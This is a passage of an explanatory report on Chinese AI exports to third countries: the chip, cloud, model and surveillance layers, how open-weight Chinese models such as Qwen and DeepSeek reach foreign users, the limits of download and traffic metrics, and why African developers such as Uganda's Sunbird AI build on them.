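# Chinese AI exports to third countries: the competition for influence, and concerns about safety and military use

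## What is China exporting, and why do third countries matter?

Chinese companies export language models that anyone can download, rented computing time, AI chips, whole data centres, and camera systems that recognise people and vehicles. Many of the buyers are governments and firms in the Middle East, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. A third country, or swing state, is one other than China, the United States and the closest US allies that can get AI from either side. Some deliberately use both, such as Brazil, which is building one Chinese and one American AI supercomputer, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026).

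Western governments and researchers object to this trade, arguing that Chinese systems have weak safeguards against misuse, carry the Chinese state's views, or strengthen the Chinese military and other militaries. These objections concern different products. Chinese officials describe the trade as help with development that preserves the buyer's sovereignty. Buyers tend to talk about price, control and a lack of alternatives.

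### The AI stack

An AI service needs chips, data centres to house them, cloud software to share them among customers, a model, and an application that people use. These layers make up the AI stack. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in 2025 that the White House also counts standards as part of the "full stack".

| Layer | Main Chinese suppliers | Main American suppliers | Route to a foreign buyer |
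|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Huawei (Ascend), Cambricon | Nvidia, AMD | Sale of hardware, for many countries under a US licence; rental through a cloud |
| Data centres and cloud | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Rental of capacity; a contract to build a site, often with a loan |
| Models | DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Free download, or paid access over the internet |
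| Applications | Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Hikvision | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Microsoft | Apps and subscriptions; state contracts for surveillance and public services |

China is weakest in chips. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that Chinese semiconductors get more state support than any other layer of the AI stack but still do not match Nvidia's performance. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. By August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers for them without completing a sale, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. Its bid to the Egyptian government covered 2,008 chips, roughly equivalent in computing power to a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Washington began assembling a rival offer. Two weeks later, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre using Nvidia technology, according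 to Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. Malaysia, meanwhile, was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national project despite an American warning, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

Huawei now also lets overseas customers use its chips without importing them. On 30 November 2026 it began selling time on clusters of its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Supply remains the difficulty. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judged in July 2025 that China could not make enough AI chips even for its own needs. The shortage may be easing. In 2025 Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best model because it could not produce enough of its best, but the Egyptian bid included its top-end series.

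American cloud providers lead their Chinese rivals in size. Carnegie puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 59 percent of the world's capacity in very large data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*, from 2025, gives the same three companies close to two-thirds of world cloud spending, against less than ten percent for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei together. These figures include the American and Chinese home markets, so they are a poor guide to market shares in third countries such as Indonesia or Kenya. In Southeast Asia, Chinese providers typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Chinese state banks also lend to buyers, often on condition that they spend the money with particular Chinese firms.

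Models are the layer where Chinese companies compete best. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download, run and modify it, though the training data usually stays private. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and customers pay to have their software send it requests and receive answers through a connection called an API.

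The divide between open and closed models only roughly matches the one between Chinese and American models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and Chinese labs sell API access to models they also give away. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that when Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. Although the weights are public, the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

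Others can also build on published weights. DeepSeek, for example, trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on the output of its own much larger R1, so that cheap hardware could run a model with some of R1's ability. The result is a derivative model, because it began from existing open weights. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it works on closed models too because it requires only the stronger model's answers.

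Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. They can do less about misuse when the model is open. The operator of a closed model can add a filter on its servers or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall an open model once it has been downloaded, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test what models can do and how well their safeguards work.

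Chinese companies have been exporting AI applications for governments longer than any other kind. Huawei claims to have supplied "Safe City" systems, which combine AI cameras, face recognition and policing software, to more than 700 cities in over 100 countries (Thibaut 2026, *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*). In the Egyptian bid, Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company, offered a similar system that would recognise vehicles and individuals and match them against a national population database. It would use the same chips and come under the same contract as the rest of the bid.

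### From telephone networks to language models

Chinese technology companies reached most of these markets long before they had AI to sell. Beijing began urging firms to expand abroad in 1999. Huawei and ZTE, China's two big telecoms equipment makers, found Africa easier to enter than Europe or the United States. Thibaut writes that by 2021 Huawei had built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks and half of its 3G networks. A 2015 Chinese policy document introduced the idea of a Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of the Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme. The Atlantic Council counted over 750 Chinese-financed projects in telecoms, data centres and digital government across 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, worth more than $70 billion. New commitments tapered off after 2020.

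Thibaut describes the Digital Silk Road as a flexible framework rather than one plan with one budget, and notes that Tencent and Alibaba applied the label to existing investments in Southeast Asia to win political support. Cables and networks dominated until 2019, when an American campaign against Huawei made Beijing quieter about the initiative. Since 2023 Chinese leaders have revived it with more emphasis on services, training and AI. AI was a small part for most of this period. RAND and AidData, two research organisations, found 155 officially financed Chinese projects that used or enabled AI in 65 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth $4.5 billion.

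In October 2022 the US government put export controls, rules that require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, on the most powerful chips for training language models and on the machines for making chips. Huawei and iFlytek had already been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019. Exports to organisations on that list need a licence, which the department usually refuses. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts how Chinese labs rushed to catch up, many of them starting from Meta's open models. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), American labs then concentrated on ever larger frontier models, while China, short of chips, focused on open development and rapid deployment.

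In January 2025 DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones at lower cost. Within weeks DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets.

Both governments published plans that July. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* commits the United States to driving adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide, and an executive order of 23 July added a programme to export the full AI stack. Days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China released a 13-point Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which promotes international cooperation on AI and is part of a wider diplomatic programme for developing countries. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) point out that both plans favour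 open models, which was a change of direction for the United States.

### Money, standards and leverage

Where governments such as Egypt's and Malaysia's buy their AI matters to other countries, partly because of the revenue. The developing world has 85 percent of the world's people and about 40 percent of its output, according to the Atlantic Council, and Carnegie argues that export earnings pay for the research that keeps a company at the frontier. More users also generate more data for improving the product.

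This argument is weaker than it looks for downloaded models. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines pays Alibaba nothing and sends it no usage data. Alibaba gains if the ministry later rents its cloud services, and Sharma describes the free model as a way to draw users to them. The telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE earned a smaller share of their revenue outside China in 2023 than in 2019, though the pandemic and sanctions make the decline hard to interpret.

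Standards are the second concern. China has reportedly signed 108 agreements with 65 national, regional and institutional partners that tie infrastructure finance to Chinese technical standards, according to Thibaut. Washington has the same ambition. The White House's 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, states that American "standards, and governance models" should spread worldwide. It is doubtful that exporting language models does much to spread technical standards. The blogger bturtel argues in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that models are interchangeable in a way that operating systems never were, because they take in and produce ordinary language. The concern is stronger for rules on data security, privacy and model safety. Many states are still drafting these, and Carnegie expects a major supplier to have a say in them.

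Of the reasons third countries matter, leverage worries governments most, and the clearest examples of it so far are American. Shipments of AI chips to Egypt have needed Washington's permission since 2023, and about 40 countries are in the same category. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Its investment ministry promised to obey export control law while reaffirming a "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interest".

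China may be acquiring a similar tool. Its commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report that Fortune (2026) summarised. The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* adds that the limits might apply only to future models.

### What it costs to switch

The more it costs to replace a supplier, the more leverage it has, and that cost rises steeply down the AI stack, from models to buildings.

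Replacing a model can be easy. bturtel notes that developers who use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection, can often switch by changing a single parameter in their code. No supplier can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. Switching does get harder with use, since a ministry that has trained a model further on its own records, and whose engineers know one model family, would have to redo some of that work. Downloaded models also become outdated. Sharma argues that customers really depend on the next release, which the lab may choose not to publish, but calls this dependence shallow for now because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not locked in.

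Switching chips is harder, because programmers write software for a particular maker's hardware. The standard example is Nvidia's CUDA, the software through which programmers use its chips. Chinese companies are trying to build something comparable by adapting models to Chinese chips before release. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips from its first day, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their chips from its first day. If popular models came to run best on Chinese chips, choosing a free model could lead users to buy Chinese hardware later. That has not happened yet. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, according to Sharma, and DeepSeek and Moonshot themselves still use Nvidia hardware.

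A data centre is hard to replace. Carnegie points out that leaving an established cloud means paying for new infrastructure and software and retraining staff. Thibaut adds that one purchase encourages others, because a government with a Chinese network has practical reasons to choose a compatible Chinese cloud, and then applications that run on it. A police camera system tied to a population database would presumably be even harder to replace, since the police would also have to move the data and change their daily routines.

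Telecoms provides a real example of what it costs to remove Chinese technology. Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, Congress provided another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

### The comparison with Huawei's 5G sales

That experience shapes how Washington sees Chinese AI. In *America Lost the 5G Race*, Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026) argue that the United States is about to repeat it. In their account, American officials and companies trusted in superior technology, while much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East bought Huawei equipment that was "good enough, cheap enough". The United States issued warnings after the equipment was in place, and they came to sound like a sales pitch. Krejsa et al. concede that AI differs in that its inputs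 are more varied, consumers drive more of the market, and the competition is more visible.

Sharma makes a more useful distinction, between the weight file and what is built around it. The comparison with telecom equipment fails for the file, since a buyer can copy it and keep it forever, and no government can embargo it or remove it like a radio mast. The comparison largely holds for the rest, which involves the same lenders, bundles and training schemes in many of the same countries. Ethiopia shows how such a deal can affect the buyer. In 2006 ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, without asking the government to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government became dependent on ZTE and lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

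There is less public evidence of the spying that Western governments feared. Journalists reported that the Chinese-built African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa was sending data to China every night, but Sharma finds no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage.

The comparison with telecoms is weakest on supply, even for data centres. Huawei could ship telecoms equipment in volume, and the American manufacturers that might have competed had largely disappeared. In AI, American companies design the scarcest component and dominate the cloud, and the US government responded to a Huawei bid in Egypt within weeks. Still, The Next Web notes that Huawei became the world's largest telecoms supplier by starting with small shipments to markets that Western firms had neglected. The 2,008 chips Huawei offered amount to a trivial amount of computing power, but a first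 sale would have shown that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can meet it.

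## How do Chinese models reach users abroad, and how many use them?

Huawei has struggled to sell AI chips abroad, but Chinese language models do not depend on those sales. A programmer in Nairobi can use a DeepSeek model through a phone app, a paid API hosted in China, an American cloud service or a copy on a local server. Among open-weight models, Chinese ones now lead on most public measures of use. Those measures mostly classify models by the developer's country, not the user's, so they provide little evidence of how many people in Kenya or Indonesia use Chinese AI.

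### Four routes to a foreign user

The simplest route is the developer's own app or website. The user's question goes to the developer's servers, which send back an answer. The developer pays for the computing and can change or withdraw the service at any time.

Companies that want a model inside their own software can use the developer's API and pay by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Each request carries the user's question, background data and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3, according to *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). DeepSeek's app and API raise the sharpest privacy concerns because they send this text to servers in China. Alibaba also sells Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its own cloud platform, according to *Alibaba AI models hit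 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Those customers use a Chinese provider, but not necessarily a server in China.

Open weights make a third route possible, because any cloud company can run the model on its own machines and sell access. Amazon and many smaller "inference providers", companies that run models for paying customers, do this. Many of these providers own no chips. They lease computing capacity from cloud firms and resell it, although some have begun buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. The user's text goes to the host and need not reach the Chinese lab.

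Finally, users can download a model's weights and run it on their own machines. A small model fits on a laptop, while the largest need a rack of servers. Requests don't have to leave the user's own network, so outsiders can't count them.

Hosted and downloaded models are hard to trace, even for investigators. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China spent seven months in 2026 examining how American companies use Chinese models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. They found that use was already wide but much of it was hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. A customer of such a product may never learn that it runs on Qwen. Public data on use is likely to be worse for countries that have held no such inquiry.

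### Chinese models on American chips

Third parties serve Chinese models to the world from data centres full of American chips, according to the Fortune article *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026). American companies design nearly all the AI chips now running in data centres. American cloud companies rent machines with those chips to inference providers such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, which use them to run Chinese models for customers. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also publishes resources that help companies run Chinese models on its hardware.

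Publishing model weights lets Chinese labs get around China's shortage of chips. A lab with only Chinese chips would struggle to serve millions of foreign customers, but foreign hosts can supply the computing power instead. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but a host that runs a downloaded model for its own customers isn't renting chips to a Chinese company.

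Bresnick and his co-authors conclude that American success in chips and cloud services undermines the goal of spreading American models. A government could buy an Nvidia data centre with Washington's approval and then run Qwen on it. The White House, in planning to export the full stack, assumes that a country that buys the chips will also take the models.

It is less clear how much the United States loses from this. Nvidia still sells the chips and the American cloud company still rents out computing power, and buyers find these layers the hardest to replace. The Chinese lab may earn little. Moonshot's licence terms for Kimi K3 apply to hosts with more than $20 million in annual sales, but a lab that sets no such condition gets no fee from the host. Bresnick and his co-authors also count wider adoption as a gain for China's soft power. That seems doubtful where the host has renamed the model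 and the user does not know who made it. The stronger worry is about developers, who know which model they are building on and get used to working with it.

People can use Chinese models without Chinese hardware, which weakens the idea of a single Chinese stack. For example, someone can run DeepSeek on Amazon's servers without buying anything from Huawei. Downloads of Chinese models are therefore poor evidence that China is gaining control of infrastructure abroad. Sales of Nvidia chips are similarly poor evidence that buyers are using American models.

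### App and model downloads

The best-known figure for Chinese AI abroad is that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets in early 2025. Download counts do not show whether people used the app more than once, and they exclude people who use the same model through a website, an API or another company's product. Download rankings also reflect new interest, so an app that most people already have can rank below one that many are trying for the first time.

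Downloads of the models themselves are easier to follow, because Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, publishes its counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and sorted them by where their makers are headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million. Across all kinds of models, Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese ones made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year.

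These figures count any request to the site for a model's files as a download, so the number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of users. Software teams often set up automatic tests that download a model each time they run, which inflates the count. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one download. People can also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and these figures leave out those downloads.

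Small models account for most downloads because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Among models whose size is known to Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters (the numbers in the weight file) account for 83 percent of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's summer figures. Qwen benefits from this. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs combined.

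Lambert and Brand accept these limits but argue that other usage data follow the same trend. Their argument holds for the overall shift from American to Chinese open models, but not for individual models. Meta's Llama family was still second in total downloads in March 2026, but had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten open models by August 2025. A Xiaomi model reached 27 percent of the traffic in that top ten within weeks of its release, with no matching surge in downloads.

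The US government has also used download counts. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). That is almost an elevenfold increase, but from a small total in the month DeepSeek became famous. Even in January 2026, DeepSeek had only 128 million downloads by Lambert and Brand's count, a fraction of Qwen's.

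CAISI also found, however, that one strong Chinese model was adopted slowly. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model yet. A month after release, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The comparison with gpt-oss is a little unfair, since those models are much smaller and small models attract more downloads. The comparison with R1, which is very large like Kimi, is fairer and suggests that a strong Chinese model does not automatically find users. One month is early, though. Lambert and Brand compared Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, with the tenth most downloaded very large model at the same age. Kimi K2.5 had 1.6 times as many downloads after a week and nearly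 ten times as many after three months.

Alibaba's own download figures are much higher than anyone else's. In August 2026 it claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months. Rai compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the counts may not be comparable. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a record month, while Alibaba's claim implies an average of about 500 million a month soon afterwards. Growth may explain part of the gap, and Alibaba may also have included downloads from other websites and of other kinds of model.

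### Derivative models

Building on a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivative models are better evidence that developers have chosen it. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Qwen was gaining roughly 200 a day. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn figures by 凤凰网科技, reports that Qwen had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that pace. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

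Many of the derivatives listed involve little new work. Some are just the original model compressed to run on a cheaper machine. Qwen still led when Lambert and Brand excluded such repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads, accounting for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. But few derivatives are likely to have many users, since 86 percent of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

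Undercounting matters more for governments and large firms. A bank or ministry that trains Qwen on its own records will probably keep the resulting model private, so no count will include it. Derivatives also make it harder to separate Chinese models from American ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones.

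### Paid traffic

Traffic through a paid API comes closer to actual use, and the best public source for it is the model marketplace OpenRouter. Open-weight models processed 31 percent of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models near the top of the ranking processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

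Some reports make the lead look larger. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models with 19.0 trillion for American ones in one October week. The comparison leaves out 66 trillion of that week's 172 trillion tokens, probably because the national figures cover only the models at the top of the ranking.

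Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter because they cost much more per token. A few heavy users can also shift the token count. By November 2026, AI agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task) accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but 21 percent of its requests. In October, their requests averaged 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for customers who appeared to be human.

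DeepSeek overtook Google on 3 August 2026 to become the first open-model maker to lead OpenRouter in weekly requests, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). The lead in tokens is therefore not only a result of long agent requests.

OpenRouter's customers, however, probably care more about price than most AI users, because they have chosen a service designed to make switching between models easy. The figures also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, and people who use chat apps or run models at home. On Vercel, a platform for web applications, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

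Figures like these tend to lose their context when people repeat them. For example, Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models grew from 1 percent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025. Nobody measures global AI workloads, so these figures are most likely shares of traffic on a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

### One country, very different shares

An invented country shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose it has four groups of AI users, with the following activity in one month:

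| User | Model | Downloads | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory running automatic tests | Qwen | 900 | 10,000 |
| Telecoms company's customer service | DeepSeek, on its own servers | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Start-ups | Llama and Google's Gemma | 99 | 490,000 |
| General public | ChatGPT | 0 | 7,500,000 |
| **Chinese share** | | **90%** | **20%** |

Chinese models account for about 90% of the downloads (901 of 1,000) but only about 20% of the requests (2.01 million of 10 million). Depending on which measure it used, a newspaper could truthfully report that China dominates this country's AI or that about four-fifths of the country's AI use is American.

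Download figures can also understate use. If the laboratory stops its tests, the Chinese share of downloads falls from 90 percent to 1 percent, while the Chinese share of requests stays at 20 percent. Suppose instead that the laboratory keeps testing and the telecoms company replaces its chatbot with agents whose requests are 24 times as long as everyone else's, roughly the ratio on OpenRouter. Chinese models would still handle 20 percent of requests, but they would process 86 percent of the country's tokens. OpenRouter would record none of this, because nobody in the table uses OpenRouter.

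### Figures by region

Figures for individual countries are scarce. The broadest are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used any generative AI product. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share at 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4 percent in Singapore. iAfrica, using the same data, reports much lower shares in African countries, with Egypt at 14.8 percent, Nigeria at 10.1, Kenya at 8.7, and Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia all below 8.

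These percentages cover American and Chinese products together, so Chinese products could dominate a country's AI market and still reach only a small share of its people. If a third of Kenya's AI users relied on a Chinese app, for example, they would make up less than 3 percent of working-age Kenyans. The estimates leave out people who benefit from AI without using it themselves, such as patients of a clinic that runs a downloaded model.

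Microsoft, the source of these estimates, also competes in this market by selling its own AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that America must win the race to spread AI as well as the race to invent it. Microsoft bases the estimates on usage data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Where few people own a Windows computer, the estimates depend mostly on these adjustments. Microsoft acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect".

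The available surveys miss the countries that matter most here. Mozilla's 2026 survey of some 1,400 developers found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones did, by a margin of 12 percentage points. The headline question does not distinguish Chinese open models such as Qwen from American ones such as Llama. The regional results cover South America and South Asia but have no category for Africa, or for any Middle Eastern country except Israel.

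Evidence for Africa therefore consists mainly of reporting and individual projects. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but gives no figure. One of its examples is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model built on Qwen 3. Sunflower's developer has used Google's Gemma for newer work.

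## Why do developers in Africa and Southeast Asia choose Chinese models?

African developers who use Chinese models mostly cite low cost and the freedom to modify the model, often to teach it a local language. Both advantages come from open weights, so Google's Gemma models, which are also open-weight, offer them too. Chinese companies offer further advantages, including free computing time and, in countries such as Kenya, a data centre that the government already uses.

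Much of the evidence on African developers traces back to one New York Times article of August 2026. Its reporters interviewed more than 20 developers, policymakers and executives in Kenya, Uganda and elsewhere. In a passage reproduced by Human Progress, they wrote that thousands of African developers had turned to Chinese models in the previous year. Chinese state media then retold the article's success stories. The interviews show why some developers chose Chinese models, but not how typical those developers are.

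### Owning a model instead of renting one

Several developers compared using a Chinese model to owning a house and using an American one to renting, according to 环球时报's *美媒：当非洲人遇上中国AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American article. Developers can retrain and keep a Chinese model, but with an American one they have to accept the provider's prices and limits.

JibuDocs, a Kenyan start-up, is the example journalists cite most often. To turn paper records into searchable databases, its founder, Sentai Simons, adapted a Chinese open model to about a million legal files. Simons spent about $25,000 on development and maintenance and believes a commercial service such as Claude would have cost over $1 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

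Running a model in-house also keeps the data in-house, which matters to a bank that handles identity documents. But it takes engineers, servers and powerful chips. As allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) points out, the firm then depends on hardware and cloud suppliers instead of an AI lab.

Some companies use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses Zhipu's GLM for coding, data extraction, classification and some customer service, and sends complex or sensitive work to Western models. Many African developers still pay for American models when they write software, and most of the money in Kenya's AI sector goes to American companies.

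### How Sunbird AI built Sunflower

Sunflower, released in October 2025 by the Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI, is the best-documented African case because its developers published their methods and test results. Sunbird AI has partnered with the government since 2023. Officials have called Sunflower "the ChatGPT for Uganda", according to the China Media Project. Uganda has about 40 languages, and most AI products cover only a few of them. Farmers use Sunflower to get weather forecasts and crop advice in their own languages.

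There is little text in Ugandan languages online, so Akera, Ouma and colleagues (*Sunflower*, 2025) scanned out-of-print books, transcribed more than 500 hours of radio talk shows, and gathered dictionaries, folklore and Bible translations. They taught the languages to two Qwen 3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by training them to predict the next token in this text. They then trained the models on sample translations and answers, and finally on pairs of good and bad answers to reduce invented facts and endless repetition.

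The language training for the larger model took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $256 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour. Collecting the text must have cost far more. Open weights are useful to a small non-profit because somebody else has already paid for the expensive part of training, and the local team can add the text that only it can get.

Sunbird tested Sunflower on translation between English and 31 Ugandan languages. It scored each translation from 0 to 1 by how closely its short sequences of letters matched those in a human translation. The larger Sunflower model came first in 24 languages, and averaged 0.435 when translating into English. Among the models that Sunbird had not trained, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, did best at 0.408 and the chat model from China's DeepSeek did worst at 0.308. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.354.

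Ernest Mwebaze, who led the work at Sunbird, told reporters that the team chose Qwen because it had handled Ugandan languages better than Meta's or Google's models. The published results support this only in part. Before Sunbird's training, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 were both close to useless at translating these languages. Qwen made fewer word errors, but Gemma scored higher on matching letters (0.227 against 0.192). Sunflower scored 0.400 on the same measure.

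On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, a small version of Google's Gemma 2 got 38 percent right and the much larger Qwen 3 got only 28 percent, barely better than guessing. A comparison of Qwen and Gemma after the same Ugandan training would be more useful, but Akera and colleagues do not report one. Mwebaze may well have seen a difference between the trained models in private tests. Still, most of Sunflower's skill clearly comes from Ugandan data.

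The project's other tools and its funding also came mostly from outside China. Besides Nvidia's chips, the team used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the radio programmes and a Meta translation model to produce extra training text. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work.

### Why Sunbird also uses Gemma

Many of the people Sunbird AI wants to reach don't read easily or have a good internet connection. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* describes farmers in northern Uganda who need advice in their own languages but often can't use text-based tools. These users need a model that understands speech and runs on cheap devices.

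Qwen 3 takes only text. According to *Sunflower-Speech*, Sunbird had to attach a separate audio model so that the Qwen-based Sunflower could handle speech, along with a layer that converts the audio model's output into a form Sunflower can process. The combined system includes the full 32-billion-parameter model, which is far too large for a phone.

Google's small Gemma 4 model takes speech directly. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* describes a 2026 version that was trained on 69 African languages and accepts up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. Speech remains difficult for this version, which gets about one word in six wrong in Swahili and half in Luganda. Munga adds that small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, need less computing power to run and fit on phones.

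Sunflower had also given answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system, and allAfrica reports that this led the developers to use a Google model for another project. Munga mentions only the practical reasons. Both accounts may be right, but Sunbird still uses Qwen. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* describes another 2026 model, for text in 67 African languages. On the same translation test, this model scores 0.56 for Luganda and 0.49 for Acholi, compared with 0.47 and 0.35 for the Gemma version. The higher scores are unsurprising because the model is several times larger. Sunbird appears to use Gemma for speech and small devices, and Qwen where accuracy in text matters more.

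Other African developers have chosen Google from the start. Crane AI Labs builds Swahili models on Gemma that work offline, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Google has an interest in publicising this customer, but the example shows that weak internet connections favour small open models from any country. American companies also support African languages. Google has worked with African universities on an open collection of speech data, and Meta's translation project covers more than 50 African languages, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026).

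### Are Chinese models cheaper?

The leading Chinese models are much cheaper per token than the leading American ones. In June 2026, a million tokens of output cost about $3.40 from Moonshot's Kimi, $25 from Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 from GPT-5.5, according to 华侨网's *训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), which summarises a Foreign Policy article.

In November 2026, OpenRouter customers still seemed to be paying roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for the mostly Chinese open ones. This estimate is based on OpenRouter's shares of tokens and spending, and assumes that the two cover similar periods.

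A customer, however, wants finished work and not tokens. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, partly because some reason at length before they answer, and they fail at different rates. If the customer checks every attempt and repeats the failures, then:

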